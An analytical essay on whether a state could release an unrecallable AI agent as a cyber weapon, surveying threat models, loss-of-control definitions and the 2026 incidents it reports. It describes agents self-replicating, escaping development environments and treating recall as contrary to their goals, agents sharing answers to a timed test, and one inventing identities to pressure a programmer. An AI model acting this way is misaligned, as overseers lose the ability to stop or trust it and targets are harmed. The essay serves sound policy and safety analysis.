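# Rogue AI as a state weapon: what it would mean and how plausible it is

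## What would it mean for a state to use a rogue AI against a rival?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the effective control of any person or organisation. A government would use one as a weapon by knowingly releasing it to damage or destabilise another country, accepting that nobody, including the government itself, could redirect or stop it afterwards. In an ordinary cyberattack or military use of AI, an operator stays in charge throughout.

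No field has an established name for this idea. AI safety researchers write about systems that escape human control, and military ethicists write about autonomous weapons. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that both groups have neglected the overlap between these subjects. They say the safety researchers are vague about how a runaway system would do damage, while the ethicists concentrate on physical "killer robots". The question of states using rogue AI is mostly about software, because software can copy itself and needs no supply line, whereas a robot that escapes its commanders soon runs out of fuel and ammunition.

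### AI agents and what it takes to control one

An AI agent takes a goal and works towards it through many steps, using software tools, with little or no human direction, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. An agent might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try another approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes agents as systems "that can act in the world with limited human oversight". With less oversight, people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm.

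Control of such an AI is harder to define than it seems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even authors who discuss loss of control at length seldom explain what control is, and defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever sets the goal needs the means to sense what is going on, decide what to do, intervene, and repeat the cycle. Those means must be strong enough to cope with whatever gets in the way, and must not work against each other. The goal-setter must also be able to change the goal when circumstances change.

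A government controls an AI agent if it can set the agent's goal, see what the agent is doing, and stop it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control similarly, as the point when humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The ability to see what the agent is doing is the easiest of the three to forget, but without it officers would not know when to use a working stop command.

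"Recall" here means the deployer's ability to redirect or stop a system after its release. Much of what follows turns on who has it.

### Three uses of the word "rogue"

Writers use "rogue", and the related phrase "loss of control", to mean several different things. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed definitions in laws, policy documents and research papers and found no consensus. Some definitions require that a system operate "outside of anyone's control", in the words of a statement that international experts signed in Shanghai in 2025. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal requires only that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming".

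These definitions cover different systems. Air Canada's chatbot, which Chin and colleagues cite as an example of misaligned goals, offered discounts against company policy. Read literally, the senators' wording covers the chatbot, although the airline could have switched it off at any time. An agent that follows its orders exactly but that nobody can recall is outside everyone's control, even though it has disobeyed no one.

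"Rogue" also has a political use. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) refers to "rogue states" such as North Korea, which has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. An AI system that North Korean hackers use to steal is still following instructions, even though the state may be rogue. An early essay by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, calls an autonomous system "potentially rogue" if it could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. An agent that wrecked a single country's election would probably not do enough harm to meet that definition.

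Here, "rogue" means only that an AI is outside anyone's control. The AI may be obedient or disobedient, and the government behind it may be respectable. The loss of control need not be permanent, though official definitions disagree on this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the EU code, as Stix and colleagues read it, does not imply that the loss is irreversible. The EU reading is more useful for this subject because even a temporary loss of control can do harm. If defenders remove an agent's last copy after three weeks, it was still rogue for long enough to disrupt an election. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments settle on one clear, shared definition.

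### Instability inside a state and between states

"Destabilise" is ambiguous too. It can refer to state instability, which is a breakdown in a government's ability to govern, keep order or provide basic services. Vermeer (2025) means this kind of harm when he writes of a threat to "government continuity" in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. It can also refer to strategic instability, a condition between states in which a crisis or accident is likely to lead to war. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, covers both. It warns that a rogue AI could become a new kind of threat actor, and that powerful AI could turn a fairly stable situation between states into a war, skipping the usual steps of escalation.

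An attack could cause a political crisis inside the target country or a military confrontation between the two states, and either can occur without the other. A country might lose its voter records, postpone the vote and face a constitutional dispute without ever learning who attacked it. Or the attack might do little damage but be discovered, leading both countries to send troops to their shared border. A government that released a rogue AI would presumably want to cause the political crisis while avoiding the military confrontation.

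### How a rogue system can serve a purpose

The idea of a state using a rogue AI as a weapon seems contradictory. If the system does what the government wants, it looks like a weapon under control rather than a rogue AI, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see why anyone would call it a weapon.

A government can use a rogue AI against a rival by choosing when to release it, what to target and what opening instruction to give, even though it has no control over what the AI does afterward. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. They also distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing control of one's ability to influence the world. A government could lose control of the AI and still keep some of its ability to influence events. If it only wants to disrupt a neighbour's election, an agent it cannot steer may be good enough.

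The idea is coherent, but it works only for coarse aims. A government that wants a particular candidate to win has to respond as the campaign changes, so it needs to be able to recall the agent. It also needs recall to bargain. If country X offers concessions halfway through the attack, a government can accept and call off an agent it directs, but it has nothing to offer in return if it can't recall the agent. Without recall, it also has no way to protect its larger goals, such as keeping the damage out of its own networks, if the agent spreads further than intended.

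### One order, six cases

Dubber and Lazar call a fully autonomous cyber weapon built for a state a military AI cyber agent, or MAICA. In their example, a state sponsor instructs one to "disrupt elections in country X". The agent then plans its own attack on the country's electoral computer systems, chooses the date that would leave officials least able to recover, and carries it out. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a weapon. The same election disruption could arise in six different ways.

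In the mildest version, an officer must approve each action the agent proposes before the agent takes it. The government can therefore end the operation the same day it changes its mind.

An AI agent can be autonomous without being rogue, though people often confuse the two. A directed agent may work alone for weeks and choose every action itself, but it still belongs fully to the government that can stop it.

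In a deliberate uncontrolled release, the government gives the same instruction but builds no means of recall, or destroys the one it had. The wording of the order then matters a great deal. An order to "disrupt elections in country X", for example, has no end date, so an agent that could keep itself running might still be disrupting elections after country X has a new government that the attacker wants good relations with.

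Loss of control begins like the case of the directed agent, with officers who intend to keep the ability to recall it, but the recall fails. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which tension eases and commanders try to recall an autonomous unit, but its software treats the recall as contrary to its objective to "defend at all costs" and the unit carries on. Control can also be lost earlier. Dubber and Lazar consider an agent that escapes its development environment before any government has chosen when to release it.

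The attacker might instead subvert an agent that already belongs to the rival. Suppose a foreign service tampers with the agent that country X's electoral commission uses to keep its voter roll up to date. If the service can now steer the agent, it has acquired a directed agent running on its victim's machines. If the tampering has left nobody able to direct the agent, it is rogue only if the commission also can't shut it down. The commission often could, since it owns the machines.

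Finally, a state might shelter a rogue system that it did not make. For example, criminals might lose control of an agent, which then spreads to computers in a third country and interferes with elections in country X. The host government might notice but do nothing because country X is its rival. This resembles the way a government may put up with a proxy, an outside group that carries out operations for it or with its tolerance. But a government can at least talk to a proxy. With a rogue AI, it can seize the machines on its own soil but may have no control over copies elsewhere.

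| Case | Who set the goal | Who can stop the system | Who knows whose it is | Rogue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans approve each step | The attacking government | The attacking government, at any step | The attacking government; country X must investigate | No |
| Directed agent | The attacking government | The attacking government, through recall | The attacking government; country X must investigate | No |
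| Deliberate uncontrolled release | The attacking government, once, at release | Nobody, unless defenders remove every copy | The attacking government; country X must investigate | Yes |
| Loss of control | The attacking government, though the agent may have departed from its goal | Nobody, unless defenders remove every copy | The attacking government, which may admit or deny it | Yes |
| Subverted agent | Country X at first, then perhaps the attacker | The attacker if it can steer; country X if its own shutdown still works | Country X knows the agent as its own; the attacker knows about the tampering | Only if neither side can stop it |
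| Sheltered system | Its original maker | The host government, on its own territory only | Perhaps only the maker; the host may know no more than where it runs | Yes, while copies survive out of the host's reach |

Real events would not always fit one row. A government might keep a working stop command but refuse to use it. For country X, that is hardly better than a release without recall, so it makes sense to count it as deliberate uncontrolled release. Strictly, though, the system is not yet rogue, because the government can still stop it and other states can press the government to do so.

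Publishing a model is also different from releasing an autonomous system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But the parameters are a file that does nothing until someone runs it, and whoever runs a copy controls that copy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, accordingly discusses released parameters and released autonomous systems separately. The autonomous systems it describes could obtain computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. Not all of them would be dangerous, but one that was could be extraordinarily hard to stop.

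Deliberate release and loss of control are the hardest cases to tell apart from outside, because they differ in what the government intended, while country X sees the same agent doing the same damage. Intentions matter a great deal to the response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or some other source. In a deliberate release, two of those answers could be true at once, because the attacker would be a rogue AI that a government had sent.

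### Where published work concentrates

Most published work concerns either directed use of AI or accidental loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. A deliberate release belongs under both headings, which may be one reason it gets so little attention. Work on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), which can run long cyber campaigns without human supervision, similarly separates tools that states direct from systems that operators lose control of.

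A few authors do allow that loss of control could be intentional. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes "deliberate design choices" among the sources of AI behaviour that defeats human oversight. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that loss of control can come about structurally, by accident or intentionally, but their intentional case is a "rogue actor", and they stress that a single individual would be enough. They mention ChaosGPT, an agent that someone instructed to cause harm and that achieved nothing. Bengio likewise attributes the deliberate building of a rogue AI to "genocidal humans". In his essay, military organisations create one by mistake when they give an agent more autonomy to make it better at cyberwar. Even Dubber and Lazar, who write specifically about state weapons, trace a rogue MAICA to a deployment gone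 wrong or an escape before deployment. In nearly all of this work, governments want to keep control and sometimes fail, but hardly ever give it up on purpose.

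## Which threat models describe this?

Four published threat models come close to the idea of a government releasing an AI weapon that nobody can recall. A threat model is an account of who might do harm, why and how. The MAICA and HACCA models concern cyber weapons that states build and then lose control of. The third describes a single person who releases an agent. The fourth, a work of fiction, is the only one in which governments release rogue AIs on purpose.

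### MAICAs: a weapon that gets away

Dubber and Lazar start with two reasons a government would have to build a fully autonomous cyber weapon. One is coercion, since a state that can cut off a rival's electricity, fuel or water can threaten to do it. The other is what they call a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut the country off from the internet. They expect this to appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Because rivals have the same motives, each state is under pressure to field its weapon before testing it properly, which makes an accident more likely.

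An accident alone would not be a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar concede that a rogue agent in one rack of one data centre is as fragile as a single runaway robot. They argue that the danger changes once the agent has copied itself across many networks, either because its makers designed it to or because it worked out that copies would help it finish its task. Its parts could then run in different countries, with spares of each, and the remaining parts could replace whatever defenders removed. Nobody could be sure they had found every part. Dubber and Lazar suggest that removing the agent entirely might mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. Meanwhile it would keep attacking infrastructure, as its makers built it to do.

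Their biggest assumption is that copying would make the weapon impossible to remove. Their evidence that AI can attack is a survey of tools that each handle one stage of a cyberattack. They admit that a reliable system for planning and coordinating a whole operation was still only a technical possibility in mid-2025, and that a large model spread over distant machines would run slowly and depend on unreliable connections. They call these engineering hurdles and expect well-funded states to clear them within a few years. That may be right, but the research they cite on distributed AI comes from companies and universities, where nobody is trying to switch the machines off.

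Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too fragile, because they fail when they meet something unexpected and an enemy would feed them misleading information. Dubber and Lazar reply that a computer network is easier to interpret than a battlefield, since its traffic follows fixed rules and carries its own labels. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two computer worms that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, although each was only a few hundred kilobytes long and could not adapt. They accept that this doesn't fully answer the objection.

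The second objection is that copying a large model means moving a great deal of data, which defenders ought to notice. Dubber and Lazar reply that intruders have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies such as the insurer Anthem without anyone noticing in time, and that an agent would not need a full copy of itself on every machine.

This is in tension with their first reply. WannaCry and NotPetya show how far simple code can spread, but a model of several hundred gigabytes is about a million times larger than either worm. The cybersecurity experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made the same objection in 2026, warning that so much data moving around a monitored network would look suspicious. The experts are describing monitored networks, while Dubber and Lazar are counting on the many networks that nobody watches closely. The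 objection therefore limits where such an agent could run but doesn't rule it out.

The third objection is that governments could ban these weapons, as they have limited the spread of nuclear arms. Dubber and Lazar answer that cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and that inspection would ruin them, because a weapon's owner would have to reveal the software flaws it relies on. Code also leaks, as it did when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency, and other attackers soon had them. A ban would least restrain the states and criminals most willing to take risks, and it might make defenders complacent. This is the most convincing of their three replies, but it shows only that a ban would be hard to enforce, not that a MAICA could survive on its own.

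### HACCAs: a tool that could become an attacker

The HACCA model, from March 2026, describes a similar threat in more detail. Besides working unsupervised, a HACCA must be able to attack well-defended networks and manage its own machines, money and copies. The model defines the skill required using a scale from the research organisation RAND, which sorts cyber operations into five levels of operational capacity (OC).

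| Level | Typical operation | Most that one operation can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | An amateur attempt | One person for several days, $1,000 |
| OC2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, $10,000 |
| OC3 | A criminal syndicate | Ten people, $1 million |
| OC4 | A standard operation by a capable state, such as Iran or North Korea | 100 people, $10 million |
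| OC5 | A top-priority operation by the United States, China or Russia | 1,000 people, $1 billion |

A HACCA must have at least OC3 capability, equivalent to ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. The HACCA paper sets the minimum there because at that level opportunistic break-ins give way to campaigns that matter to governments. Attackers at this level hit Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, in 2021. The threshold only defines what counts as a HACCA. The paper's rough extrapolation is that the first systems will meet it between 2028 and 2030.

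The chain begins with the United States and China, because early HACCAs would cost tens of millions of dollars and need the best AI models. A government with a HACCA could launch on demand operations that now take specialists months to prepare. As costs fell, other states and criminal groups would follow. For the most part, the HACCA paper predicts that familiar kinds of cyberattack will become cheaper, more skilled and more frequent. The worst effects would fall on organisations that already struggle to defend themselves, such as regional utilities and hospitals.

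They are less sure than Dubber and Lazar that states will rush. The United States and China, the governments best able to build these weapons, might hold back because an advantage lasting only months isn't worth the cost, or because early systems are too unreliable. The two governments might also prefer to automate separate parts of an operation, which would be easier to control than one fully autonomous agent.

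The two models also differ on coercion. Dubber and Lazar think the power to damage infrastructure is valuable as a threat. The HACCA paper argues that cyber weapons make poor threats, however destructive they are, because a state can't prove it has access to a rival's power grid without helping the rival find and remove that access. The HACCA paper's argument is stronger, and it weakens both of the motives that Dubber and Lazar describe. A dead hand, for example, can only deter an enemy who believes it exists and would work.

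In the HACCA model, an agent escapes control through misalignment, an adversary's interference or unforeseen interactions between agents. It then becomes a threat actor in its own right, with no government behind it. Staying rogue is harder, because the agent must pay its own running costs, keep to its goals and resist its makers' attempts to disable it or regain control. According to the HACCA paper, an early system would probably run out of resources before it did much damage. Later ones might survive in small numbers, much as cybercriminals do, while constant pressure from the authorities kept them from spreading. The paper treats the worse outcomes, in which rogue agents improve themselves rapidly or acquire something like the power of a state, as unlikely but serious enough to prepare for.

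That verdict is more careful than Dubber and Lazar's and fits the evidence better. It still assumes that a rogue agent could support itself, and the HACCA paper acknowledges that this part of the model is more speculative than the part about tools.

### One person and one agent

The chain of events in *Superintelligence Strategy* is much shorter. It starts when one person tells an existing, capable agent without safeguards to "survive and spread". The agent copies itself to scattered data centres and steals money to pay for larger projects. It breaks into cameras and private messages to find material for blackmail. In the simplest route to catastrophe that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, the agent takes over humanoid robots, uses them to make and release biological weapons, and then rebuilds industry under its own control.

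The paper calls this a simplified baseline, and it leaves a lot out. The agent has to be good at theft, blackmail and biology, and the robots have to be capable of laboratory work, although the paper calls current prototypes rudimentary. The scenario also depends on nobody interrupting any of it. The argument shows how little it might take to start such a chain of events, but gives almost no basis for judging how likely the chain is to reach its end.

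If one person can release an agent, a government certainly can. But the individual in the paper wants to cause harm, while a government has an economy and a population that the agent might damage too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect states to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states.

They do think major powers might knowingly risk losing control, but in a different setting. In a race to build AI far beyond human ability, officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control because they think falling behind would be worse. Those officials would still expect to keep control, whereas a government that releases a rogue AI as a weapon gives it up deliberately.

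### A fictional scenario with state-made rogues

The fourth model is a story, *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*. It follows *AI 2027*, a well-known fictional account of rapid AI progress, until mid-2026, when a developer publishes a model that can copy itself between cloud services without human oversight. Some people run it carelessly, and others send it out with a mission, some cryptocurrency and instructions to multiply. By November 2026, about 100,000 rogue AIs are at large.

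In the scenario, 70% of the 100,000 agents aim to make money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, 7% pursue miscellaneous goals and 3% aim at destruction. The 20,000 or so cyberwarfare agents start with resources from governments. States like these agents because a state can hide that it sent them, or that anyone sent them deliberately. The agents also take risks that human operators would avoid, and they earn some of the money needed to run them. Many of the 100,000 still follow their original instructions, but they are rogue in the sense used here. The cyberwarfare agents are a clear case of deliberate uncontrolled release.

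The story also includes blowback. In early 2027 China steals Agent-2, the most advanced American model, and both countries send out more autonomous cyber agents. The total reaches about a million agents, a quarter of them for cyberwarfare. Some copies of Agent-2 rent computers from a cloud provider, where somebody recognises the model, extracts it and sells access. Within a month of its deployment as a weapon, anyone with enough computing power can run it, and a terrorist group starts using it to develop a biological weapon.

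The shares are very weak evidence. The ranking rests on the argument that agents with starting money and a single-minded interest in profit would multiply fastest, and that state funding would put cyberwarfare second. This might justify the order, but the figure for cyberwarfare could as easily be 2% or 40%. The account of motives is also incomplete. Deniability and a tolerance for risk are reasons for a government to want an autonomous agent, but they don't explain why it would also give up the power to stop the agent, since one it still directed could offer much of both.

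### How 2026 compared with the scenario

The scenario got the direction of technical progress roughly right. In 2025 five leading models attempted the 86 tasks in *RepliBench*, which cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's parameters, setting up on new machines and staying there. None posed a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the component tasks. A year later, Landymore reported in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, had found models copying themselves onto other machines without human help. The scenario had placed the first such AI in early 2026.

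There is no public sign of the wave of rogue AIs that the scenario predicted would follow. In the scenario, governments set up teams to hunt the rogue AIs and news coverage causes a brief panic, so a real population of 100,000 should have been hard to miss. Some of them could have stayed hidden, but the scenario did not predict a hidden population. The scenario's writer also did not expect much damage at this stage. A companion piece, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, calls the rogue AIs of 2026 "too dumb to be a major concern".

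In a series of incidents in 2026, agents under a company's or institute's control behaved in ways nobody had authorised. In the largest, thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to swap answers to a timed test. Volunteers then found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). In a safety test described by Scientific American, an agent running on the Anthropic model Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed a volunteer programmer to approve malicious code. The programmer refused, and the UK's AI Security Institute declared a security incident after it detected unusual network traffic.

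Whether these agents were rogue depends on the definition. Krueger (2026) had used the word in March in *Rogue AI is already here*, which opens with an agent whose code a software engineer had rejected. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, places a group of incidents at Level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 4. But agents taking a company's test are presumably running on computers the company pays for. If the company could switch them off, they were disobedient but not rogue in the sense used here. They also had no mission from a government, and they didn't come from a published model that strangers had sent out to multiply.

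One of the scenario's smaller predictions came true early. In the scenario, the Department of Defense begins quietly hiring the leading American AI company by November 2026. The real department already had partnerships with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI before the HACCA model appeared in March. The parent scenario, *AI 2027*, has been more accurate than this offshoot. Staff at the forecasting company FutureSearch had found *AI 2027* farfetched, but a year later the company wrote that many of its specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality".

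### The four models against the six cases

| Case | MAICA | HACCA | Unleashed agent | Fictional scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans approve each step | Outside the model | Outside the definition, though states may prefer less autonomous tools | Not part of the argument | Not among the rogue AIs |
| Directed agent | The starting point | The main expected use | Not part of the argument | Not among the rogue AIs |
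| Deliberate uncontrolled release | Nearest example is the dead hand | Two passing references | Central, but one individual does it | Yes, by governments, for cyberwarfare |
| Loss of control | The main danger | A tail risk | A separate danger in the same paper | Careless users at first, later an escape from a company |
| Subverted agent | Not developed | An adversary takes over the agent's communications | States sabotage rival AI projects in order to disable them | Outsiders persuade state agents to hand over copies of the model |
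| Sheltered system | Not developed | Possible in weak states or North Korea | Not part of the argument | Some countries welcome rogue AIs as workers |

The dead hand belongs in the third row because a government that sets one up arranges for a weapon to act when nobody may be left to recall it. Until then, though, the government can dismantle it, and Dubber and Lazar present it as a motive for building MAICAs, not as a way of losing control. They also urge governments not to give such weapons to proxies for the sake of deniability, because a careless partner could let one spread. There too, the government would risk losing control of the weapon without intending to.

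Of these threat models, HACCA covers sheltering in the most detail. A rogue agent might offer money to corrupt officials or a militia in return for a safe place to run its computers. Stronger states would mostly find this too dangerous, because the agent might turn on them and other countries might attack it on their soil. The HACCA paper names North Korea as a possible exception, since the country already funds its weapons programmes with cybercrime.

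### Could a military order outlive control?

The HACCA model includes two extreme outcomes, a nuclear crisis and a self-sustaining population of rogue agents. It attributes both to accidents, misperceptions and unexpected behaviour, and explicitly not to deliberate choices. For example, a HACCA might stray into systems connected to nuclear weapons, and the country that owns them might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack.

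Even so, the paper touches on deliberate release twice, without developing the idea either time. It mentions in passing that an agent might operate independently because someone designed it to. It also lists ways a rogue HACCA could keep running despite having an off switch, and one is that the developer refuses to use it. If that developer is a government that wants to hurt a rival, this amounts to deliberate uncontrolled release.

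A longer passage looks closer to this scenario. Most HACCAs would begin with a military or intelligence task, and the authors suggest that they could keep pursuing a badly specified task after humans lost control of them. A large rogue population might keep trying to destroy a particular adversary, or to start a war between two other countries by making attacks look like the work of one of them. The authors loosely compare such a population to the Islamic State, which pursued radical aims patiently and did not care about international order.

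A government considering deliberate release would have little use for a weapon that nobody can steer if it soon stopped targeting the rival. In this case, the AI would keep following its original order to attack the rival.

But the HACCA paper also expects a rogue agent's objectives to drift over time, and it leaves open whether drift would make the agent more or less dangerous. An agent sent against country X might stop attacking it, or widen its attacks to include the country that sent it. The destructive goal in the passage also persists by mistake, because somebody specified the task badly. A government relying on the same effect would need an order good enough to last for years without correction, and nobody has shown how to write one.

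Above all, the government in this passage never meant to lose control of the weapon. The HACCA paper calls for secure means of control as a condition of any deployment, and it assumes that a state would use those means if it still had them. An order given before control was lost can explain why the weapon might keep attacking the intended enemy, but not why a government would choose to give up control.

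## Why would a government release an AI it could not recall?

A government that wants to attack a rival with AI can use a directed agent, which it can still stop. To deliberately release an AI it could not recall, it would also need a reason to give up the ability to stop it. The most likely reasons are fewer traces leading back to the government, the ability to attack at scale with few resources, automatic retaliation, the use of proxies, and desperation. Only secrecy and automatic retaliation make the loss of recall useful in itself, and they conflict because the threat of retaliation deters a rival only if the rival knows about it.

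### How a recall channel can expose its owner

To be able to recall an agent, a government must maintain a channel to the machines where it runs, and that channel could expose the government's involvement. Investigators who find one of those machines can watch for messages and try to work out who sends them. Helping the agent in other ways, such as setting up servers for it or restarting it after a shutdown, carries a similar risk. In the HACCA model, the risk of exposure may push states towards giving an agent more autonomy even when they intend to keep directing it.

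An enemy might also exploit the channel, a risk the owner avoids by releasing an agent without one. The HACCA model includes a hypothetical case in which a rival state gets into an agent's command channel and turns the agent against its owner's infrastructure. Even a channel that carries only a stop command is a weakness, since a defender who learned the command could end the whole operation. The command has to work only for the owner, even if an enemy captures a copy of the agent and studies it for months.

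Avoiding attribution is the best argument for giving up recall, but cutting the command channel removes only one kind of evidence. Investigators can still look for evidence of who built the agent, who paid for it and who chose the target. A long operation also gives them more to find, because defenders can examine each new machine the agent enters, and the agent's makers can't call it off when an investigation gets close.

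A government can also limit an agent without communicating with it. It could build in an expiry date, or add a separate monitoring program that shuts the agent down if it behaves unexpectedly. Until it stopped, the agent would still be rogue in the sense used here, because nobody could redirect it, but the harm would have a limit. However, the agent might remove these safeguards, and nobody has shown that they would hold in a system designed to get past other people's security. Still, a government that wanted secrecy would have good reason to try an expiry date before giving up on limits.

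### Cheap scale

A shortage of skilled people limits what states can do in cyberwar. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine after the 2022 invasion achieved less than many expected, partly because Russia had no large standing force that could keep up a high rate of attacks through a long war. Thousands of copies of an AI agent could ease that shortage, but agents that the government still directed would ease it just as well. Releasing them saves only the work of supervising them and, if they can support themselves, the cost of running them.

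It is hard to say how much money that is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations that differ by six orders of magnitude. But for a state that can afford to build such an agent, a team of supervisors is probably a minor expense.

Control could also weaken less deliberately as a government deploys more agents. Officers can read every report from ten agents but not from ten thousand, so they would no longer know what all the agents were doing. This would normally count as loss of control, but it would be close to a deliberate choice if the government foresaw it and kept adding agents.

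Large numbers of unsupervised agents would also suit only some kinds of attack. Cyber weapons are bad at destroying one particular target at a set time. They work better when there are many possible targets and hitting any of them is enough, such as when a government wants to disrupt business across a country.

### Retaliation after the government is gone

Dubber and Lazar's "cyber dead hand" is named after a real nuclear system. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, or Perimeter, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead.

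An enemy planning a first strike might hope to kill the leaders before they can respond, or expect the survivors to hold back for fear of making things worse. A system that retaliates automatically removes both hopes. Schwartz and Horowitz compare using one to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. The government gives up control to make its threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on a sample of British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help in certain ways. Some saw a vague threat, others an explicit nuclear threat that humans would carry out, and others an explicit threat backed by an automated launch system. Explicit threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. All three studies found at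 least some evidence that automation helped further, but Schwartz and Horowitz call that evidence somewhat inconsistent.

The automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with vague threats, they increased public support for military spending and reduced it for nuclear disarmament. The public, but not the politicians, also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

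These results probably overstate what a cyber version could do. Everyone in the experiment already knew that nuclear weapons work. A state with a cyber dead hand would struggle to prove that its weapon works without revealing how. It would also have to advertise the system, so a government that wanted to avoid blame could not use the same agent.

Perimeter was also less automatic than its nickname suggests, since somebody had to turn it on and an officer in the bunker had the final decision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that once the system was triggered, there would be little chance to override it or calm the crisis. The paper also gives the example of an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had one minute to overrule the system, but they trusted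 it and did not intervene.

Iran showed in 2026 that a state can prepare for the loss of its leaders without handing the decision to a machine. Its Revolutionary Guards had long had 31 commands, each able to fight on if the enemy destroyed the others (The National, 2026). American and Israeli attacks killed the supreme leader, the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the Guards' commander on the first day of the war, but Iran kept firing. Its foreign minister said that military units were "acting based on general instructions given to them in advance" (quoted in The Soufan Center, 2026).

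Delegating to people is also risky. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that giving mid-ranking officers the power to attack neighbouring states could lead to miscalculation or a wider war. Iran fired on Turkey, a NATO member, within days, although that doesn't prove that a junior officer made the decision. But officers can listen to a radio, recognise a new leader and obey a ceasefire. The National reported that the foreign minister presented the arrangement as a way for Iran to "decide when – and how – war will end", a choice it would lose with a dead hand that nobody could recall.

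### Handing the agent to a proxy

Governments already use outside hackers to distance themselves from attacks. Lohn notes that cybercriminals often live in countries whose governments protect them from their foreign victims and may direct or influence them. A government could give these criminals an AI agent and let them release it.

Recent Iranian hacking suggests that this distance doesn't last. In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized four web domains. It said Iran's intelligence ministry had used them to claim credit for hacks, publish stolen data and call for the killing of journalists and dissidents. Two carried the name of Handala, a supposed hacker group. The Record reported that Handala had just taken credit for an attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, and boasted of wiping thousands of its devices. The FBI linked Handala and several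 other online identities to the ministry, in operations going back to 2022.

Retaliation may also reach the people involved. In June, Israel National News' *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026) identified the dead commander as Yahya Hosseini Panjaki and said that a Telegram channel affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards had confirmed his role. The Handala name did not protect him, although he may have been a target for other reasons, since Iran and Israel had been at war that year.

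Using a proxy group gives a government little reason to give up recall. If the group can stop the agent, the agent isn't rogue, and the government already has its distance from the operation. If the group can't stop it, the government takes on all the risks of a release and adds witnesses who might talk. Proxies also have their own interests. Members of APT41, a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, have also attacked video game companies for personal profit. A group like that might copy a powerful agent or sell it. Dubber and Lazar expect that a weapon that spread too far would severely damage the state's reputation and foreign relations.

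### What the government would lose

Governments rarely do as much damage as they can. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, has not tried to crash China's economy, although it may have ways to do serious harm. It has to consider the risk of retaliation and of collateral damage to American interests. An AI that its government could not recall might ignore both.

Retaliation would fall on the government, since threatening the AI would be pointless. Generous and colleagues argue that deterrence needs an opponent who can recognise a threat, weigh the costs and change course, and that an uncontrolled AI probably wouldn't do this. Sanctions and legal liability might not affect it. A victim unable to pressure the AI would have more reason to pressure whichever state it suspected was responsible.

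The attack might also fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that even well-resourced states find it hard to inflict severe, targeted damage through cyberattacks, as opposed to smaller and less specific damage. A government that has cut its link to an agent can't see an attack going wrong and change the plan, and it might not even know whether the agent is still running.

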